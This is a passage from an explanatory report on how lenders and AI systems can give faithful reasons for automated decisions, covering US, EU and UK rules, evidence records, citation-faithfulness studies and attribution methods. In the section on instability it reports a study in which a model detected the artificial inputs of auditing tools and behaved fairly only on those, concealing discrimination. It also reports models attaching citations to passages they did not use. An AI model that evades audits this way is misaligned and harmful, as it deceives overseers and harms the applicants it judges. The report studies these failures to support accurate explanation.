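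The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to defining faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real reason even if the applicant can't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The invented letter that listed job history and debt as the reasons would break this rule, because it omitted the postcode, which accounted for the largest gap in the applicant's score.

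The commentary doesn't prescribe one method of choosing the principal reasons, but it accepts comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reporting the largest shortfalls. Suppose one in ten of the invented lender's applicants lives in a listed postcode, and this applicant's income is average.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Shortfall |
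| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode | −12 | −1.2 | 10.8 |
| Years in job | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Debt ratio | −15 | −12 | 3 |
| Income | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The postcode comes first, but the notice could list only "area of residence, length of employment, debt ratio". The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, or give figures. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is also unlikely to help. An applicant who received that notice would know what counted against them but not that the postcode alone had made the difference. American law therefore has strict rules about which reasons a lender names but requires little detail about them.

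In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The bureau also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that a lender relying on them must be able to validate the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on its sample form when the true reason is something else, such as data about an applicant's shopping.

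The circulars have less legal force than Regulation B. They give the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing the regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so a lender or applicant should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give specific, accurate principal reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it remains even if a circular is withdrawn.

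A related law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that uses a credit report to name the agency that supplied it and disclose any credit score used, along with the key factors behind the score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Because of this law, the Californian with the score of 820 at least learned that SageStream had produced the other score. Neither law, however, entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider the refusal.

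### California and Colorado from January 2027

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, which include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

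Before it makes a decision, a business must tell the person its purpose, how the system works (including which categories of personal information affect the output), and what rights they have. Afterwards, the person can ask what logic produced the output about them and how the business used it. The business may include the parameters behind the output but need not, and it can withhold trade secrets. Unlike the CJEU, the rules don't require disputes over secrecy to go to a regulator or judge.

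People can also opt out of the automated process, unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. These rules may help rejected borrowers less than rejected job applicants, because the underlying privacy law exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes much of what a bank holds on a loan applicant.

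Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and let people correct the data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, then passed a new measure, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. Many summaries of "the Colorado AI Act" still describe the 2024 text, so businesses preparing for January will need to consult the new one.

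### The UK and the voluntary guidance

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can make such decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests, which EU law doesn't allow. Mills & Reeve point out that the organisation must still tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the outcome, including through human review. The ICO has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement under the new rules.

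An older ICO publication, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, remains one of the fullest official lists of what an explanation might contain. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* describes six types:

- Rationale covers the reasons for a decision, in accessible terms.
- Responsibility covers who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- Data covers which data went into the decision and how the organisation used them.
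- Fairness covers the steps it took to avoid bias.
- Safety and performance covers the system's accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.
- Impact covers the effects on the person and on society.

The ICO lets organisations choose which types of explanation to put first. Its guidance is about how to comply with the law, but an organisation doesn't break the law merely by departing from the guidance. Fairness and impact explanations go beyond what a faithful explanation needs, because they concern whether the decision is justified.

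The four principles that Phillips and colleagues set out for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology are voluntary too. They call for systems to provide explanations, for those explanations to be accurate and understandable to the intended users, and for systems to operate only under the conditions they were designed for and with sufficient confidence in their output. The last principle, which the report calls knowledge limits, has hardly any counterpart in the laws above.

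The closest international standard is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on ways to make AI systems explainable. It describes aims and methods for different audiences but sets no threshold for a faithful explanation, so a lender can't cite it as proof that a refusal letter is accurate. The EU wants harmonised standards to give the AI Act's requirements technical detail, and it gave their delay as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

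### Which items the rules cover

The table shows how far these rules cover the items that a faithful explanation should disclose. "Yes" means the law requires the organisation to give the affected person the item, or the guidance recommends it. "Partly" means the duty is weaker, covers only some cases or depends on how a court reads a general phrase.

| Rule or guidance | Data used | Weights | Uncertainty | Limits | Human review | Correction |
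| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US credit law | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| California's rules | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
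| ICO's six types (guidance) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Phillips and colleagues (guidance) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |

The requirements in the table are weakest on uncertainty and limits. The Consumer Credit Directive's reference to the "risks" of automated processing might cover the chance that a score is wrong, but a lender could read it more narrowly. From December 2027, the AI Act requires developers to describe accuracy and foreseeable risks to the deployer, but Article 86 does not clearly oblige the deployer to pass that description on to the person affected. The invented lender could obey every law in the table without disclosing that its formula ignores savings, or how many applicants with a score of 33 would have repaid.

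## Recording the evidence behind a decision

Most of the rules above require an organisation to tell people which of their data it used. A year after a refusal, the organisation can do that only if it kept an evidence record. This record is made at the time of the decision and includes everything the system received and the version of the system used.

### Why the record can't wait

Suppose the invented lender revises its list of high-loss areas every quarter and keeps only the current one. The applicant complains eight months after the refusal, by which time their postcode has come off the list. An employee types the same details into the system and gets a score of 45, which is an approval. Nothing in the lender's files explains the refusal. The employee will probably look for something that could, and will easily find the applicant's modest income and some debt, so even an honest employee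 can end up writing a rationalisation.

Language models make this worse, because more can change without the lender's knowledge. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article by Piernot and Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP, points out that developers update or replace the models they host, so a system may behave differently in autumn than it did in spring tests. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Without those, they may be unable to tell which configuration produced a contested result.

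If the organisation has kept everything, a rerun can reproduce the decision exactly. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) set open models to always pick the most likely next word, had them choose between candidates, and then repeated each question unchanged. All 1,264 repeats gave the original choice. A lender that uses a hosted model can't count on this, because the developer may have retired the version that made the decision.

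### What to store

The record has to cover more than the application form. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) follow information through seven states: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They want an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects. For an explanation, it also helps to sort items by source, because the source determines who can correct them.

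| Category | What to store |
| --- | --- |
| Facts the person supplied | The value as entered, the date and the wording of the question |
| Data from third parties | The supplier, the value received and the date |
| Derived scores | The result, the items behind it and the version of the calculation |
| Retrieved documents | The exact passages, in the order the system received them |
| Tool results | The request, the reply and any error |
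| Instructions and thresholds | The full prompt or formula, the settings and the cut-offs |
| Human input | Who confirmed or changed what, when and why |
| Patterns learned in training | The exact model version and whatever the developer discloses about its training data |

The record should include the wording of each question, because an income of 40 thousand euros before tax is a different fact from 40 thousand after tax. If a language model wrote a reasoning trace, the record should include that too, even if the applicant never reads it.

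Patterns learned in training are the hardest evidence to record because no item in the file contains them. The 12-point deduction in the invented formula reflects what earlier borrowers in those areas did, and nothing about this applicant would show why it is 12 points and not five. Even the developer of a language model can't list the patterns it learned. The most useful record is the model itself, or access to the version used, so that someone can later run changed cases through it.

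The record should also list what the lender held but did not pass to the system. Leaving an item out can be good practice, as when a lender keeps nationality from a scoring model, or a fault, as when an applicant uploads proof of savings that never reaches the model. In both cases, the record needs only the item's name and the reason it was left out.

The record needs to show why an item is missing. The lender may never have asked for it, the applicant may have left a box empty, or a request to a credit agency may have failed. Software often fills such gaps without recording that it has done so. If the agency hadn't answered and the invented lender's software had counted the blank as zero debt, the applicant would have scored 48 and got the loan.

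The list of evidence behind a decision should come from the input, not from the model's account of it. When Rastogi asked models which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints named something that was in the profile. The models were small, and film trivia is very different from lending, but anyone can check such a complaint with a text search if the input has been kept.

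### A record for the invented loan

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Refused on 3 March 2026 at 10:42; score 33 |
| Version | Formula 7; high-loss list of January 2026 |
| From the applicant | Income 40 thousand euros before tax; two years in job; postcode |
| From third parties | Debt ratio 30 per cent, from a credit agency on 3 March |
| Derived | Postcode on the list: yes. Points: +16, −15, +4, −12 |
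| Documents | None |
| Tool results | Credit agency request and list lookup both succeeded |
| Instructions and thresholds | Full text of formula 7; approve at 45 or more |
| Human input | None |
| Learned in training | Weights fitted to the lender's loans from 2018 to 2023 |
| Held but withheld | Date of birth and nationality, by policy |
| Missing | Savings and repayment record, which the lender never requested |

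Anyone with this record can redo the sum by hand, but only if the lender has also stored copies of formula 7 and the January list, since their names are useless once somebody overwrites the files. The entry for human input also matters legally, because it shows that nobody reviewed the case, so the stricter European rules on fully automated decisions apply.

### Having, citing and using

People often confuse three claims about a piece of evidence: that the system had it, that the system cited it, and that it affected the answer. The invented letter cited credit history as the reason, but the system never had that information, and a check of the record can reveal this immediately. The record is much less useful for showing whether an item affected the answer, because that requires comparing the answer with the one the system gives when the item is changed.

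Even for the simple formula, the result depends on which debt ratio is used for comparison. With no debt, the applicant would have got the loan, but with the average ratio of 24 per cent, they would have scored 36 and still been refused. The next section discusses how to choose the comparison.

Cases where only some of the three claims are true are most common in systems that answer from documents. Suppose the invented lender adds a language model that answers loan officers' questions about its lending policies. Software searches the policies for relevant passages and places them in the prompt, and the model writes an answer with a citation after each statement. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An officer asks how long an applicant must have been in their job, and the model answers "two years" and cites the handbook. The cited passage was in the prompt and does set a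 two-year minimum. But two years is a common rule in lending, so the model could have produced the answer from training and added the citation because the passage matched.

A citation doesn't show whether the model used the passage it cites. The usual way to get citations is to number the passages and ask the model to cite them by number, which *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) describes as a "soft" instruction that the model may not follow. The prompt in *VeriCite* (2025), a method for improving citations, requires every sentence to cite at least one passage. A model that follows this prompt will cite a passage even for a sentence that draws on none of them.

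### Checking whether a passage supports a claim

To check whether the cited sources support an answer, a reviewer splits it into claims, reads the passage cited for each one, and judges whether someone who had read only that passage would accept the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of systems that research a question and write long cited reports, describes the standard measure as citation recall, the fraction of claims that their cited sources support.

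Human checking is slow, so developers use software instead. Some use a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and others ask a general language model. Neither is very reliable. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models on a deliberately hard set of citations, only 18.4 per cent of which had factual support. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted citations that are sound with the share of sound citations that are accepted, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The differences were too small to show that any model was better than the others. A lender that relies on such software should have people check a sample of its results.

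It is worth checking that a cited document supports the claim, because a citation that fails this check misleads anyone who relies on it. But the check doesn't show where the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) therefore treat support and faithfulness as separate properties of a citation. They define a citation as faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. When the last condition fails, they call it post-rationalisation, meaning that the model produces an answer from training and then finds a document that agrees with it.

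### Citations that a few words can move

Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. They collected its cited answers to real search questions, then copied a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four words, into a different document and asked again. If the model now cited the altered document, it seemed to be matching words. It cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when that document was a random one, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else. The test was designed to provoke the fault, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

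They also lacked a control, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) pointed out in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, which repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

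Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9 and 15 per cent of citations followed the planted words, compared with only 2.9 per cent on questions about other web text. The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. There, 79 to 90 per cent of answers cited the altered document, but every unaltered answer cited it too. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11 to 20 per cent. They also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully.

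Khan and Bhuyan concede that their results could have an innocent explanation. Once the claim has been planted, the altered passage does contain its words, so a model that cites that passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This explanation seems weaker for the cartoon, where a better source was available, but nobody has checked by hand how often it applies.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B single-fact questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. That decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its own answer was not among the most decisive signals. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. The study shows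 that this mechanism exists in one small model answering simple questions, and other systems may work differently.

### Removing passages and rerunning

A direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a procedure that works as follows:

1. Split the text in the prompt into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and measure how probable the original statement is when the model has only the rest. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
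3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the result from which sentences remained: log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v is 1 for a sentence that stayed and 0 for one that went.
4. Read each weight w as that sentence's contribution. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on few sentences.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, and two sentences were mainly responsible for the statement. The method can also find a sentence that the model misread. A check for supporting passages would miss that sentence, because no passage supports the mistaken statement.

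ContextCite needs the model's word probabilities, which developers of the leading commercial models generally do not provide in the form it requires. *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024) needs only the answers. It removes combinations of sources until the answer changes, or starts with no sources and adds them until the answer appears. It also reorders the sources, because an answer that changes with their order depends partly on position. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) averages each document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents, an approach the next section explains for scoring models.

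Every version of the method has trouble with repetition. If the two-year rule appears in both the handbook and a staff memo, removing either one changes nothing, so each seems unimportant. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measures this effect in long documents and tests treating the copies as a set as a remedy. Edits can also affect a model's decision for reasons unrelated to their content. Rastogi found that even an irrelevant extra sentence changed some choices, and changed more when it was added to the profile the model had criticised. A removal test therefore needs a comparison in which the tester removes irrelevant text of similar length.

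The most serious difficulty is that a model may have used a passage even if it could have answered without it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) got round this by keeping the retrieved passages but replacing a date or number everywhere in them, including the titles, and asking again. A model that reported the false value had used the passages, and one that gave the true value had answered from training. Across six open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the testable claims came from training. The four larger models still attached a citation to between 89 and 100 per cent of those claims.

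The rate depends on the size of the change. It was 4.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model when the date shifted by two to five years, and 16.3 per cent when it shifted by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. The largest model often output the false date with a note that it looked wrong, which is arguably the best answer.

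Abbas and colleagues then tried, without changing the passages, to detect claims that came from the model's training. Automated support checkers did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues blame the task itself, since a model answering from training picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That doesn't quite fit their experiment, because their edit had removed the true value from every passage, and a good checker should have noticed the contradiction. The checkers seem to have missed wrong dates, which is a different worry for anyone checking loan files.

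ContextCite did no better, scoring 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the 220 claims that the 7-billion-parameter model could have produced without any passages, 191 still followed the altered passage. Removing a passage shows whether the answer needed it, which is slightly different from whether the model used it.

Newer models may have the same problem. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a contest on answering scientific questions, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from training when given noisy search results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 for citation faithfulness, while the paper's own pipeline scored 0.758. The score measures whether the cited passages support the answers, so GPT-5.5's result shows that they often did not, but it only suggests where the answers came from.

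### An invented check of 40 citations

Suppose the invented lender checks 40 citations from its policy assistant. In 36 cases the passage supports the claim, and in 22 cases removing the passage changes the answer. From these totals, the lender can tell only that between 18 and 22 citations pass both tests. To find the exact number, it has to compare the two results for each citation.

| | Removal changes the answer | Removal changes nothing | Total |
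| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage supports the claim | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Passage does not support it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

Only half the citations pass both tests, even though it would be true to report that 90 per cent are supported. The two citations in the lower left deserve attention first because the model depended on those passages and misstated them, so an officer may have applied a rule that doesn't exist.

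The 16 supported citations whose removal changed nothing may still be faithful. The lender can next remove every passage that states the same fact. Suppose this changes six of the 16 answers, which means the model had been relying on one copy or another. For the remaining ten, the lender changes the fact in every passage, so that two years becomes three. If seven answers switch to three years and three stay at two, only those three show clear signs of coming from training. For the 13 answers that changed in these wider tests, the lender knows that the passages mattered as a group but not whether the cited one did.

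As the tests improve, the share of citations with no sign of use falls from 18 in 40 to five in 40, counting the two unsupported citations that the lender didn't retest. A lender that publishes such a figure should name the test behind it and rerun the unchanged questions to see whether the answers vary on their own, since the test would count that variation as a change.

### When the developer holds the logs

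The deployer usually owes the explanation, but the developer often has the information needed to give one. For example, a hypothetical lender that rents its policy assistant holds the application, the officer's question and the answer, while the developer may hold the hidden instructions, the search results, the model version and the settings. Piernot describes a chain that can also include a cloud provider and the company behind the underlying model, each holding part of the information. Until the AI Act's postponed duties on developers apply, the deployer depends largely on its contract to get what it needs.

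The lender's contract with the developer should require the developer to return the model version and the retrieved passages with every answer, give notice before changing the model, and keep old versions available for reruns while people can still complain. Both sides need to store the same case number so they can match their logs. If the developer won't disclose its instructions, the parties could at least agree that it will preserve them for a regulator or court. A lender that can't get these terms can still log everything it sends and receives, but it should not tell an applicant how the system reached its answer.

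When several AI agents pass work to one another, the record of evidence has further gaps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* warns that summarising material between agents can corrupt both the facts and the citations. It also identifies a type of error in which an agent relies on input that an earlier agent left uncited. A log of the final prompt would then contain the claim but not its origin. Darapaneni and colleagues would therefore require a log entry for each handoff.

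### Privacy and cost

A full record puts someone's income, debts and address in one place, where thieves may want to steal them and other departments may want to use them. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. The lender can reduce the risk by storing names and addresses separately from the decision, limiting who can open a record and logging each access. Retrieved documents need particular care because an old complaint file may contain details about other customers, and the applicant has a right to a copy of their own data but not of other customers' data.

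One compromise is to store a reference to the document along with a hash, a short code that software computes from the contents. The hash can prove that the document hasn't changed, but it can't restore a deleted one. A copy is safer for passages that could decide a case. Statutory retention periods set a minimum for some records. Beyond that, the lender should keep the details for as long as a person can challenge the decision, then delete them.

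The records take up little storage. If the hypothetical lender handles 100,000 applications a year and each record is 500 kilobytes of text, a year's records total 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Testing requires far more computing, because rerunning the model 32 times for each decision would add 3.2 million runs a year. The lender can reasonably record every case and run the removal tests only on a random sample and on the decisions that people dispute.

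## Finding which factors decided a case

The evidence record lists the factors the invented lender's formula received. To find out which ones led to the refusal, someone has to change the case and rerun the formula. This is easiest with a scoring model, which takes a fixed list of factors and returns a number, because a computer can rerun it thousands of times in a second.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

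A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the case that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in 2017, and part of its appeal is that a lender can give such an explanation without publishing its model. Producing one takes four steps:

1. Decide which factors may change. A lender would normally leave out age, for example.
2. Choose a measure of distance, so that changes in euros, percentages and years become comparable.
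3. Run many changed versions of the case through the model.
4. Keep the versions that reverse the decision and report the closest one.

The invented applicant needs 12 more points. Changing one factor at a time gives these answers:

| Factor | Actual value | Value that gives 45 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 40 thousand euros | 70 thousand euros |
| Debt ratio | 30 per cent | 6 per cent |
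| Years in job | 2 | 8 |
| Postcode | Listed | Unlisted |

All four answers are true, and which change counts as the smallest depends on how distance is measured. As a proportion of the present value, the change in income is smallest. Income has to rise by 75 per cent, while the debt ratio has to fall by 80 per cent and the years in the job have to quadruple. But the lender might instead divide each change by the typical difference between its applicants. If that is 15 thousand euros for income, 12 percentage points for the debt ratio and four years for time in the job, the changes in income and debt are two typical differences each, and the change in years is smallest at one and a half. Postcodes have no natural distance between them, so the lender's software could easily leave out the postcode change, which is the only one that reveals the list.

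Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo considered comparing each refused applicant with the closest case that the bank would approve (*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, 2022). They thought this served the applicant best, but saw two difficulties. A lender estimates the line between approval and refusal from past data, so the line is uncertain. Each applicant would also get a different comparison, which a bank might struggle to explain to its customers.

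### Sharing out the points

A feature attribution gives each factor a number for its share in the output. It needs a baseline, the reference case or group against which the method measures the person. Nair and colleagues' approach is to subtract the baseline's score from the applicant's and divide the difference among the factors. If a model only adds up its factors, as the invented formula does, each share is easy to calculate:

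share of a factor = its weight × (applicant's value − baseline value)

This example uses new invented averages, with more people from listed areas than in the earlier American example. The average applicant earns 45,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 24 per cent and five years in the job, and a quarter of applicants live in a listed postcode. The average approved applicant earns 50,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 20 per cent and nine years in the job, and no approved applicants live in a listed postcode.

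| Factor | Share against the average applicant | Share against the average approved applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | −2 | −4 |
| Debt ratio | −3 | −5 |
| Years in job | −6 | −14 |
| Postcode | −9 | −12 |
| Total | −20 | −35 |

The totals are correct, because the average applicant scores 53, the average approved applicant scores 68 and this applicant scored 33. But the top reason is the postcode in one column and years in the job in the other, even though the formula, the applicant and the refusal are the same. The question "which factor mattered most?" therefore has no answer until someone names the baseline. This uncertainty doesn't come from the model being opaque, since anyone can read the formula's weights.

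Comparing the applicant only with people who just passed doesn't settle which factors decided the case either. Two approved applicants might both score exactly 45, one differing from the refused applicant only in living at an unlisted address and the other only in having spent eight years in the job. The postcode accounts for all 12 missing points in the first comparison, and the years in the job account for them in the second.

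*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) found the same effect in a simulation with a more realistic model. One simulated applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The missed payments contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When the applicant was compared with people who had passed with similar payment histories, and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average, heavy credit use contributed most.

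They also distinguish a factor's share in a score from what the factor reveals about risk. Suppose that applicants who are otherwise alike default 10 per cent of the time, and that learning one applicant's use of credit raises the estimate to 20 per cent. The odds of default are now 2.25 times as high, and this ratio measures how much that fact adds to the rest of the file. If two fields record the same missed payment, either one adds nothing once the other is known, although the model may take points off for both. A lender needs this ratio to judge whether a factor deserves its weight, while an applicant asking why the lender refused them needs the factor's share in the score.

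### When factors work together

Simple subtraction fails when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the invented lender took off the 12 points only when someone in a listed postcode had also spent less than three years in the job. The applicant would still score 33, but the lender would have to decide how to split the deduction between the two factors. The usual solution comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to share a group's winnings among its players. The share of factor k is:

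φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is any group of factors that doesn't include k, and v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The last bracket is the change in the score when k switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k does. The method switches the factors from the baseline's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every order, and averages each factor's effect on the score.

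In the changed formula only the years in the job and the postcode interact, so two orders are enough to show the result against the average approved applicant:

| Order | Years in job | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years switch first | −14 | −12 |
| Postcode switches first | −26 | 0 |
| Average | −20 | −6 |

The postcode's share has halved from 12 points to six, although the applicant would still have got the loan with an unlisted address. The method divided the joint effect fairly between the two factors, but an applicant who reads "postcode: 6 points" could conclude that the postcode made no difference to the decision.

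SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley's formula to any model. It averages over many reference people instead of using just one. The interventional version fills in the remaining factors from the whole population, while the observational version uses only people who resemble the applicant on the factors already switched.

The choice between the observational and interventional versions matters when factors are related. Suppose the lender's file contains each applicant's first language, which the formula doesn't use, and most speakers of one language live in listed postcodes. The observational version would give the language some of the blame, because knowing it changes the score one would expect. The interventional version would give it none, but would require running the model on people who couldn't exist. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a credit limit,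 a balance and the percentage of the limit in use, where changing one figure alone produces an impossible record, so they treat the three as one factor. The interventional version seems better for a refusal notice, since American rules allow only reasons that the lender actually scored.

### Disagreement, instability and concealment

LIME, the other post-hoc method that Babic and Cohen criticise, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered copies of the case, giving the closest copies the most influence, and uses the weights as the explanation. Nair and colleagues think LIME is unsuitable for explaining refusals when the refused and approved cases are very different, because a weighted sum that fits well near one may fit badly between the two.

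SHAP and LIME both recover the weights of a model that only adds up its factors, as the invented lender's formula does, according to proofs cited in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that different methods tend to give widely different results on complex models, and that each is sensitive to its settings.

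Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated the methods from one to five. For stability, SHAP got four, while LIME and DiCE, a common counterfactual tool, got one each. The ratings are expert judgements of the literature, made by revising every one of ChatGPT's initial estimates. They are a fair guide to a method's reputation but a poor guide to how it will behave on a particular lender's model.

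Explanations can be unstable across similar cases. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows this using real patient records and a model of 100 decision trees that predicts heart disease. The researchers calculated the SHAP value for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Age raised the predicted risk for some of them and lowered it for others, even among people of nearly the same age.

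With another model, the SHAP values for age rose steadily with age among a patient's neighbours. But when the researchers changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as the age increased. Both results can hold because changing the age also changed the SHAP values of other factors, such as chest pain during exercise. A doctor who looked only at the plot for age would have wrongly concluded that the model predicted a higher risk as this patient got older.

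Developers can also exploit these weaknesses deliberately. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues fooled both LIME and SHAP, which probe a model with artificial cases, many of them unlike any real person. Their model discriminated in real cases but detected the artificial ones and decided those without discriminating, so the explanations pointed to harmless factors. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model treats groups alike. They only sketch a proof of this general claim, but Slack and colleagues' demonstration is enough to show that an explanation free of discriminatory factors is weak evidence when the lender has a motive to hide discrimination.

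The invented lender could hide the postcode's effect without a deceptive model, by comparing the applicant with approved people from listed postcodes. They would all have the deduction, so the postcode's share would be zero, and every figure would be correct. An explanation that uses an attribution should therefore name its baseline, and an auditor should check that the lender chose the baseline before it saw the case.

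### Three tests that can disagree

Someone who can run the model can test an explanation against it. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common criteria. In the formulas below, s is how strongly the model supports the output it gave, x is the original case, and R is the set of factors the explanation names.

- **Infidelity** tests the numbers in an attribution. It changes the input by some amount I, uses the attribution φ to predict the change in the score, and averages the squared error: the mean of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Lower is better.
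- **Sufficiency** keeps only the named factors and removes the rest: s(x) − s(only R). Lower is better, since the named factors should support the output by themselves.
- **Comprehensiveness** removes the named factors and keeps the rest: s(x) − s(without R). Higher is better, since the output should depend on the factors named.

The letter that cited the applicant's job and debts shows how the last two tests can give different results. "Removing" a factor here means giving it the average approved applicant's value. With that person's nine years in the job and 20 per cent debt ratio, the applicant would score 40 + 16 − 10 + 18 − 12 = 52, an approval, so the refusal seems to depend on the job and the debts. But if the applicant kept both and had the approved person's income and postcode, the score would be 40 + 20 − 15 + 4 = 49, also an approval, so the job and the debts don't suffice for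 a refusal. The job and the postcode pass both tests, since the score is 59 when they are removed and 42 when they are kept and the other two factors are removed.

The letter passes the comprehensiveness test only because of the baseline. With the average applicant's job and debt ratio, the score was 42 and the lender still refused.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small model in which all three criteria disagree. It has four factors and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Three explanations each name their top two factors:

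| Factors named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. Removing the factors one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, and the attribution behind the top row predicts those drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But factor 1 does little without factors 3 and 4. Those two look unimportant when the tester removes either one, but removing both, which leaves only factors 1 and 2, lowers the score from 20 to 1. Similarly, when two documents stated the same rule, removing one changed nothing.

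Shanklin and colleagues argue that each criterion for a faithful explanation tests a different claim, because "these factors mattered" can mean that they were enough to produce the output, that they were necessary for it, or that the numbers assigned to them predict the effects of small changes. An attribution alone doesn't show which of these is meant. They add that removing factors can produce inputs unlike the model's training data, which makes its response harder to interpret. Anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" should therefore say which claim they tested and what they put in place of the factors they removed.

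### How a bank might choose its reasons

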